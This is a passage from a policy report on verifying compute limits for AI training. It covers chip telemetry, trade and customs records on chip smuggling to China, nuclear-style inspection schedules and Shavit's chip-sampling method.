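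An agreement can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If the reports stopped, the operator would have, say, six hours to restore them or admit an inspector. Missing that deadline would break the reporting rule even if the reason for the silence remained unclear, though it would not prove a dash.

Petrie's allowance would limit the damage even if no one had found a violation, because a chip that lost contact would stop when its allowance ran out. But the allowance would also let whoever issues the licences shut down a rival's data centres, so the rival has good reason to refuse it.

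### Seconds to report, years to fit

Ansari rates 20 chip-level mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new basic research), requiring research and development (plausible but with no working prototype), and speculative. The table combines these ratings with the other evidence on timing.

| Report | Delay once it works | Readiness | Time before the first trusted report |
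|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Hours to days | Currently deployable | Little, if the company cooperates |
| Location through Nvidia's software | Seconds to a day | In use on more than 100,000 chips | About a year from the first announcement to the first requirement |
| Training or inference, from standard readings | Seconds to an hour | Currently deployable where the operator cooperates; near-term against deliberate evasion | Little for rented chips; for a rival's own chips, as long as it takes to protect the readings |
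| Signed record of programs | Seconds, plus time to examine new programs | Parts already common, with problems unsolved | Unknown |
| Built-in count of operations | About a day | Requires research and development | 5.5 to 8 years |

The last figure comes from an earlier estimate that Ansari cites. It allows 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop the feature, and four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work began now, built-in counting would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

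Even four years of replacing chips may not be enough to prevent a quick breakout. If the world's stock of compute kept doubling every nine months, today's chips would be only about 2.5% of the total after four years, but those that hadn't broken would still work. The Ascend chips that Huawei has already sold, for example, could still complete a very large run within weeks if they all worked together. New chips with better reporting do not lengthen a rival's breakout time on old ones. To lengthen it, the rival would have to retire the old chips, or inspectors would have to attach outside devices to them.

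Software can be added to existing chips faster than new hardware can. The classifier uses nine readings that the chips already provide, so a cloud company could run it now. But many chips would need new hardware to guarantee that their owner has not altered the readings. Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear safeguards, because perfect protection against a state is unrealistic. Tamper-evident seals could come into use sooner, but someone has to inspect a seal to find that it is broken, so the delay again depends on how often inspectors visit.

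Commercial incentives can speed up adoption outside the rival's territory. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A manager at a reseller in Malaysia told Martin that the company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. No such incentive exists for a data centre inside China that runs on Huawei chips.

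### Chips that the rival makes itself

The Chip Security Act could not make Huawei add a reporting feature to the Ascend chips at Horinger or at DeepSeek's planned site. An Ascend chip would report to a foreign government only if Beijing agreed.

With that agreement, the readings would probably be available, since Rahman and Tajdari write that other makers' chips offer comparable ones. But they tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020. When they fitted the classifier to eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work, but when fitted to one consumer chip, it often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. Inspectors would therefore need recordings of known training and inference on Ascend chips before they could trust an alarm from one.

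Trust in the signature is a bigger obstacle. A chip's maker can keep a copy of the secret key, or build in a way to sign false reports, so a signature from an Ascend chip would prove little to Washington. Beijing has the same worry about Nvidia. Baker and colleagues propose checking finished chips by scanning their circuits and comparing them with a published design, but they list how to do this as an unsolved problem.

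Governments also have limited time to act. They can require a feature on most of the world's AI chips only while a few companies make them, and Ansari estimates that this period may last about as long as the features would take to develop. Each Ascend chip that replaces an Nvidia chip in China reduces Washington's control over what chips report. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external devices, which don't depend on who made the chip, might cover hardware without built-in security, but they leave open whether such devices would work in every case.

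## Trade statistics, customs records and procurement data

Sellers keep invoices for AI chips, and anyone who takes chips across a border normally has to declare them on both sides. These records exist even when the chips transmit no data about themselves. They are most useful for detecting a dash that depends on acquiring more chips. Some reach foreign analysts within days, while others come out only when prosecutors bring a case.

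### From the factory to the rack

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. A server maker then mounts them in servers, often eight to a server, and a cloud company or dealer buys the servers and ships them to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-speed memory that goes beside them. A government with access to a few factories could therefore count chips at the source. After they leave the factories, the chips pass through many companies and often several countries.

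| Step | Record | Who can read it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Monthly revenue of chip and server makers listed in Taiwan | Anyone, by the 10th of the following month |
| Sale | The seller's invoices and quarterly accounts | The seller at once; investors see only totals, weeks after the quarter ends |
| Tender or contract | Notices from Chinese public bodies | Anyone, normally within days of signing |
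| Export | The exporter's declaration | Customs officers at once; the public only as part of a monthly total |
| Import | The importer's entry | Customs officers at once; the public only as part of a monthly total |
| Delivery | The carrier's paperwork | The buyer and the carrier, seldom anyone else |
| Switch-on | Electricity use, heat and chip telemetry | The operator and its utility at once; outsiders mainly by satellite |

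A government can read its own customs declarations as soon as companies file them, so the US government learns of a declared shipment of servers from Los Angeles to Bangkok before the aircraft leaves. To follow the servers after they land, it needs Thailand's help, a commercial database or published statistics.

### When the figures come out

The United States publishes its trade figures about five weeks after the month ends. The September figures came out on 4 November and the October figures are due on 8 December, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026).

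Asian agencies usually publish sooner. Taiwan's finance ministry releases its figures around the 8th of the following month, Singapore's trade agency around the 17th and Malaysia's statistics department around the 19th. China's customs administration normally completes its product and partner-country tables around the 20th. A first release sometimes gives only a broad total, so the detail an analyst needs may take longer.

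These dates understate the delay, because they count from the end of the month and most shipments happen earlier. If the figures come out L days after the month ends, the delay between a shipment and its publication is L + 15 days on average and about L + 30 at most. For Chinese figures, that is 35 days on average and about 50 at most.

Some releases also take longer than usual. China normally publishes January and February together in March because the New Year holiday distorts both months, so a server imported on 1 January shows up in the detailed tables about 78 days later. After the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA (2025) moved the October figures from 4 December to 8 January. A shipment on 1 October therefore appeared in the data 99 days later.

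Large American companies have 40 days after most quarters to file their accounts, although many report sooner. The accounts give revenue for whole lines of business, so an analyst can see that sales rose but not who received the chips. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange, and its published accounts don't give sales figures for its Ascend chips.

Chinese public tenders could be the earliest source. Procurement rules generally give bidders at least 20 days to respond to an open tender, and public bodies must publish the contract within two working days of signing it. An analyst could therefore read about a purchase weeks before delivery. But the rules exempt state secrets, and private companies such as DeepSeek don't have to publish what they buy.

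In practice, researchers find these purchases much later. For *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were items inside much larger contracts, so an analyst who read only the notices' titles would have missed them. The study came out on 9 September 2026, seven to 14 months after the purchases.

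Commercial databases, which sell access to shipping records from some countries, give more detail than official statistics because they list individual shipments with the names of the sender and receiver. American sea-freight manifests are public, but AI servers often travel by air. Investigators have had more success with records from Southeast Asia. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of restricted chips, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. A Vietnamese company handled some of them in July and October 2024. The findings appeared on 27 May 2025, about seven months after the October shipments. Kondi found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

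### What a customs code covers

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. It groups goods by form and function, not speed, so an AI chip can share a code with the processor in a washing machine.

| Code | Official category | AI goods it may include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Chips for laptops, cars and appliances |
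| 8473.30 | Parts of computers | Boards that carry AI chips | Cases, memory boards and other components |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Many AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some plug-in AI cards | Some graphics cards for gaming |

Price helps to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Suppose a country imports 20,000 ordinary servers a month at $10,000 each. If 500 AI servers at $400,000 each also arrive, the number of servers rises by only 2.5%, but the total value doubles and the average price rises from $10,000 to about $19,500. An analyst who had both the count and the value would notice at once. Fifty AI servers would add only 10% to the value, which could easily pass for an ordinary monthly change.

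Trade statistics can show large changes in hardware shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan sent $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Lennart Heim noticed the jump in published figures. But Malaysia was also building its own data centres, so the figures could not show whether the machines stayed there.

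Analysts look for smuggling by comparing the exports that one country reports with the imports its partner reports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* does this for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Malaysia's figure is lower because the exporter is breaking the rules. Selling restricted American chips is not illegal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to avoid declaring them.

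Part of such a gap can have legitimate causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, though these add only a few per cent. Goods that leave in December may be recorded as imports in January. A larger difference can arise because China generally assigns an import to the country where the goods were made, while the exporter names the place it believes they are going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Hong Kong, China may list it under Malaysia and Malaysia may list it under Hong Kong. An analyst should therefore check Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong before treating the whole $3.2 billion as smuggling. The gap also covers two years, so it doesn't show when any shipment took place.

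Trade statistics record mislabelled goods under the wrong code. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 30 AI servers worth about $12 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had declared them as electric components and that they were bound for another Asian country. Malaysia has required permits for such shipments since 2025. The public heard of the seizure 13 days later, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026), and officials did not reveal the destination. The search found the servers before they left Malaysia, whereas the monthly statistics would have recorded them as ordinary parts or not at all.

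### One diversion case, from shipment to charge

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker with sending restricted Nvidia servers to China. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and many of them went on to China. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

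| Date | Event | Time since the middle of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers worth about $510 million go to China | |
| August 2025 | Supermicro audits the buyer's stock | About three months |
| December 2025 | The US Commerce Department inspects the stock | About seven months |
| 17 March 2026 | A grand jury files a sealed indictment | 306 days |
| 19 March 2026 | Prosecutors make the charges public | 308 days |

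Supermicro's compliance staff had become suspicious earlier, and they held up shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that the defendants deceived the inspectors, so neither inspection exposed the scheme by itself.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to this buyer and the public charges. The government therefore suspected something well before March 2026. An analyst who only has to warn a government could act on less evidence than prosecutors need to convince a jury. The 308 days are an upper limit on the detection delay for those shipments, but it isn't clear from the record how much shorter the actual delay was.

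Even so, the chips could have completed a run of 10^26 operations before the Commerce Department's inspection. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so $510 million would have bought about 29,000. If they all worked together at 40% of peak performance, they could complete the run in about 51 days. With three months for installation, it would have finished in early October 2025.

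Comparing the servers' power needs with local data-centre capacity might have raised suspicion sooner. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites press reports that the buyer was a company in Bangkok. Servers worth $2.5 billion would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An analyst could have made that comparison from shipment records and public estimates of Thai capacity, without inspecting a warehouse.

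Other cases took longer or remain unsettled. In August 2025, US officers arrested two people accused of exporting AI chips from California. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) says the exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, so the arrests came nearly three years after the first export. Investigators had export records for at least 20 shipments when they brought charges, but the records had not led to an arrest while the exports continued.

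The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to settle even a simple chip count. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Justice Department was still investigating a year after the audit, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

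### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's study, published on 29 April 2026, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute and eight times the capacity at Horinger.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that court documents and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Adjusting for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000.

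The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators discover. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. For the same number of discovered chips, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. If all the smuggled chips could be used for a single run at 40% of peak performance, 10^27 operations would take 22 days under the central estimate of the number of smuggled chips, nine days under the highest and 50 under the lowest.

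Earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, then writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's estimate and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on the same work. An error in the assumed number of sellers would affect all three.

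Open records show very little of this flow. The shipments and university purchases that Kondi traced total about $15 million, while prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege $510 million in about three weeks. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China illegally, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had not knowingly broken export rules and had found no proof against Megaspeed.

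In May 2025, at about the time of the alleged $510 million diversion, Huang said he saw no evidence that chips were reaching China, according to a Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites. He testified about 18 months later. A seller has the best sales records but also a commercial reason not to examine them too closely, so a government can't treat a company's reassurance as evidence that no chips were diverted.

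### How slow data can still give warning

A chip is no use to a rival until it is running, and installation takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter passes between the sale of a chip and its deployment, or about 91 days. For Huawei's chips, Cottier and Bye assume four months, about 122 days. If a record becomes public before the chips start work, the difference is the time left for analysis and confirmation:

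margin = time from sale to deployment − reporting lag

The table applies this to a 91-day interval. For the trade figures, it assumes that the goods cross the border on the day of sale. A negative number means that the chips are already running when the record appears.

| Record | Average lag | Longest lag | Average margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese trade figures | 23 days | 38 days | 68 days | 53 days |
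| Singaporean trade figures | 32 days | 47 days | 59 days | 44 days |
| Malaysian trade figures | 34 days | 49 days | 57 days | 42 days |
| Chinese trade figures | 35 days | 50 days | 56 days | 41 days |
| US trade figures | 50 days | 65 days | 41 days | 26 days |
| US company accounts, at the 40-day limit | 86 days | 131 days | 5 days | −40 days |
| Chinese public contracts | 2 working days | A few days | Nearly all 91 days | Nearly all 91 days |

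All the monthly trade figures leave some margin in a normal month, but company accounts often leave none. China's combined figures for January and February cut the smallest margin to 13 days, and the American delay after the shutdown cut it to −8 days. For Huawei's chips, the longer interval adds 31 days, but only domestic records such as tenders cover sales inside China.

Published investigations come too late. The All Eyes on Wagner report appeared about seven months after the October 2024 shipment and four months after the chips would have started work, and the Supermicro charges came seven months after that point. Both investigations had to trace individual shipments, which takes far longer than noticing a jump in a monthly total.

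An analyst who relies on totals can quickly detect only a large jump. If the analyst accepts one false alarm per hundred monthly figures, the formula for the minimum delay implies that a rise of three standard deviations is detectable in the first figure. A rise of two standard deviations takes two or three figures, which would use up most of the 56-day average margin for Chinese data. A rise of one takes about nine, long after the chips are in use. A rival that spread its purchases over a year and through several countries would produce only small rises in each series.

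The 91 days are also an assumption, and a rival in a hurry could install chips faster. Nvidia said in 2024 that training at the first Colossus site began 19 days after the first rack arrived. At that speed, even the average lag of Taiwan's figures would leave no margin, and only a tender notice or a record made before shipment would give warning.

Licences are one such record. Under the new US rules for Malaysia and four other countries, which WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* dates to 16 November 2026, exporters have to apply before the chips leave, so officials can first compare the order with the buyer's data-centre capacity. That check would have been useful for the Bangkok orders. Officials have no comparable record of goods that smugglers never declare.

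A lag of a month or two may be tolerable when a dash relies on new chips. A rival expanding its chip stock by a quarter would need about three months if the stock grew at the world's rate, and the first deliveries would appear in the statistics while later ones were still on the way. The data can also help other analysts decide where to look. If server imports jump while a satellite shows a nearly finished data hall, each source makes the other more convincing.

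### Chips that no border record covers

Trade figures don't include chips that a rival makes for itself. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, and China's import figures would exclude any made in Chinese factories. Imported chipmaking machines and memory appear in the figures, but they may arrive months or years before the chips are finished. Analysts can use these imports to estimate how many chips a factory could produce, but not when those chips reach a particular data centre.

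Customs records would count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as imports to the country where the servers stand, not to China. Megaspeed, for example, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes remotely used chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

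Other paperwork occasionally reveals that a company is renting servers. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings which indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, a drone distributor owns the servers and got them from an arm of an online alcohol seller. Moonshot disputes this. An analyst who searched only for purchases by AI companies would not have found the servers.

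Nor can trade data reveal a change of use, because nobody buys, declares or delivers anything. Faster publication would make no difference.

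## Periodic and short-notice inspections

Trade data don't show when a data centre changes how it uses its chips, but inspectors on site can ask what the chips are running. How soon they find a change depends largely on how often they visit. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem since the 1970s, and begin by estimating how fast a state could misuse the material it holds.

### How nuclear inspectors set their pace

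The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary (2022 edition) also estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. These estimates assume that the state has already built its facilities, tested the process and made every other part of the weapon.

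From these times the agency derives timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the goals for states that the agency has not cleared of undeclared nuclear work:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
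| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium still applied in 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

For metal, the goal for the time between inspections is at least three times the conversion time, so a state that diverted metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. Cochran finds such a long goal puzzling, because he considers a conversion time of 7 to 10 days realistic. By his estimate, American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept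 inspections less frequent than the goals.

Before a routine inspection, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some of these inspections at random without notice. States that accept an additional protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access, must also open other locations on 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a site, they can visit another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

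Inspections at some nuclear fuel factories combine short notice with advance declarations. The operator sends its operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates to compare the entries with what they find, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them.

### Iran: when the dash became shorter than the inspection interval

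During the 2015 nuclear talks, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated Iran's nuclear breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. With about 9,000 centrifuges running, Iran would have needed six to seven months starting from natural uranium, or three months using its stock of slightly enriched uranium. Monthly inspections would have given the IAEA at least two chances to notice.

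By 2025, monthly inspections might have given no warning of an Iranian bomb. That May, Iran's Fordow plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb "in a matter of days", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). On 13 June 2025 Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. If Iran had enriched enough for one bomb in a few days and taken one to three weeks to make the metal parts, it could have finished both steps between two monthly inspections.

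After a visit, inspectors also need time to reach a finding. Heinonen thought the agency would detect an open violation within about two weeks at worst. If Iran concealed its work, inspectors would have to rely on dust samples from the plant. The first results would take at least two months, and a second set of samples, with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. On 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. By November the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium at the damaged sites, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Inspectors had still not returned to those sites 518 days after the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,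 its report says* (2026), although the agency's detection goal for the most sensitive material there was still one month.

Satellites only partly filled the gap. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 60% uranium. It asked to check the stock, and Iran refused. The images showed activity at the entrance but could not show whether the uranium was still inside.

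### Inspections against a three-week dash

The nuclear method applies fairly directly to AI. A government would estimate a site's breakout time, assuming that the rival's software and data are ready, and schedule inspections at shorter intervals. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the breakout time was 18 days at a site like Horinger and 1.3 days at one 14 times larger. Large sites would therefore need more frequent inspections, as weapons-usable material does under the IAEA's rules.

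Suppose a dash lasts three weeks. If inspectors come every 30 days and the rival knows the dates, it can start just after one visit and finish before the next. Random timing removes that certainty. If inspectors draw lots every morning, so that visits come every I days on average, the chance of at least one visit during a dash of D days is

1 − (1 − 1/I)^D

With I = 30 and D = 21, this gives 51%. The table compares random and fixed timetables, assuming the rival starts right after a visit.

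| Timetable | Visits a year | Chance of a visit within three weeks | Chance of a visit within ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, fixed | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Every 30 days on average, random | 12 | 51% | 29% |
| Every 14 days, fixed | 26 | 100% | 0% |
| Every 14 days on average, random | 26 | 79% | 52% |
| Every 7 days, fixed | 52 | 100% | 100% |
| Every 7 days on average, random | 52 | 96% | 79% |

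Random timing helps most when the interval between inspections is longer than the dash. When the interval is shorter, a fixed timetable guarantees a visit during the dash, while a random one occasionally leaves a long gap. Inspectors can get most of both benefits by choosing one random day in each calendar week. The longest possible gap is then 13 days, so a three-week dash would always include a visit on a date the rival couldn't predict.

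These figures apply only if every visit succeeds. If each visit has a 50% chance of revealing the dash, random monthly visits would detect it 30% of the time and random weekly visits 79% of the time.

Past activity is harder to detect at a data centre than at an enrichment plant. Enrichment releases tiny particles that settle on nearby surfaces, where inspectors can find them long after the work has stopped, but an ordinary AI chip keeps no comparable trace of the programs it has run. Even a day's notice could let a site return to normal before inspectors arrive, so visits would reveal much more if the chips kept a lasting record.

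### Shavit's snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to record AI training. At random moments, software built into each chip would briefly pause it and copy the part of the model in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store or send out a hash of it. The operator would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

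Inspectors would then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read their hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a transcript that could have led to the hashed snapshot. The two sides would test the match without repeating the whole run, because that would take as much computing as the original.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the run, so they can check a small sample. To find one with probability p, they must inspect s chips in every monitoring period:

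s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m / T

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip can do in a day, and C is the number of chips the rival owns. T is the length of the run in days, T_m is the length of the monitoring period, and f is the number of snapshots each chip takes a day. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The factor 1 − e^(−f·T_m) is the chance that the chip also saved a snapshot.

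At a site like Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, a 30-day run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 19,500 chips, or 24% of the site, if the chips worked at their full rated speed. Shavit makes the same assumption, which makes the run harder to find because it needs fewer chips. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run would hold at least one after 30 days. A random chip from the site would therefore have a 23% chance of providing evidence, and inspecting nine chips a month would find the run with 90% probability.

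A snapshot from the first 10^26 operations doesn't prove that the run went past that limit, so the formula guarantees detection only for runs twice as large. To compensate, inspectors can set H to half the limit, which raises the sample from nine chips to 19. By Shavit's calculation, changing the length of the run raises the rival's chance of escape by less than 5%.

### During the run or afterwards

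Under the formula, inspectors would find a training run within one monitoring period of its end. With monthly sampling, a three-week run could have been over for 30 days before they found it. By then the rival could have copied the model without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. A late finding can still deter a rival that fears exposure, and other governments would learn what kind of model they now face, but they would not get advance warning.

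To catch a run in progress, Shavit suggests setting a lower threshold and sampling continuously. This need not take many more inspections. If all of Horinger's chips joined a run, 18% of them would hold a snapshot after two days, when the run was about 11% complete. A sample of 12 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of these. Most of the delay in detection would come from the gap between visits and the time needed to check the transcripts.

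Later research has changed parts of the proposal. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and expected some chips to need exemptions. Classifiers that use a chip's telemetry or supply current can now usually tell the difference on the workloads researchers have tested. The hardware has advanced less, and Ansari rates the features that treaties need most, including cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, among the least mature.

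Shavit also expected older chips without the necessary security features to matter less over time. He counted hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, and Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million.

### A treaty text and its inspectors

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are much lower than the runs considered so far, so inspectors would have to sample many more chips. The next table applies Shavit's formula to 30 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The January count was 15 million, which would have doubled by about October at the world's rate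 of growth. The table uses the same settings as the Horinger example and Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Size of run to catch (operations) | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 45,000 | 45 |
| 10^25 | 450,000 | 450 |
| 10^24 | 4.5 million | 4,500 |

The IAEA had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. To detect runs of 10^22 operations, inspectors would have to check more chips each month than exist.

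Periodic visits would also be too slow, because a site like Horinger could complete 10^24 operations in just over four hours. The draft would therefore give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, and tamper-resistant features in the chips should later reduce the number of inspections. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak performance, they would take two and a half years to reach the banned level, but could pass the lower threshold in nine days.

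Resident inspectors have a precedent in the IAEA's rules, which allow continuous inspection at facilities with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Staff there witness key operations and verify the operator's data as work proceeds. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so one post at each of 20 large data centres would need about 100. Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so they would probably be most useful alongside a site meter or chip reports. They could start investigating an alarm within minutes and confirm it without waiting for travel or a visa.

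Hidden sites require a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a place the rival has not declared because another party suspects a violation. The draft treaty lists challenge inspections as one way to find chips, along with intelligence, power monitoring and whistleblowers. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which can go beyond the usual locations, but only after the agency consults the state.

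A challenge inspection can happen only after someone suspects a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 146 days for a run of 10^26 operations. If inspectors received a tip a month into the run and arrived a week later, the run would be about a quarter complete. Without a tip, they might never come. Heinonen recalls that Iraq's and Libya's nuclear programmes were not detected immediately, and that South Africa dismantled its weapons before the agency saw them.

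The draft also differs from the IAEA model in who controls the inspections. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, a technical body would coordinate the checks, and each of the two powers could also verify compliance independently. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and discusses how three might apply to AI. Krawec rates a hardware inventory for data centres as having low feasibility for now, because it requires a central body with the power to demand one. Without a complete inventory, inspectors cannot draw a fair random sample. She thinks independent researchers could soon build a shared database of public information about AI projects, which needs nobody's consent. The IAEA updates its own database of this kind twice a day.

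### Cost, secrecy and refusal

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Weekly visits to the 633 large data centres that Hanso counted in China would come to about 33,000 a year, eleven times the IAEA's total. But few sites could finish a large run quickly. Completing 10^26 operations in three weeks at 40% of peak performance takes about 70,000 H100-equivalents, and Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites besides Horinger that seemed likely to be that large. Weekly visits to all three would total 156 a year. The reduction depends on the threshold for a large run, and it shrinks if the rival can link many smaller sites into one run.

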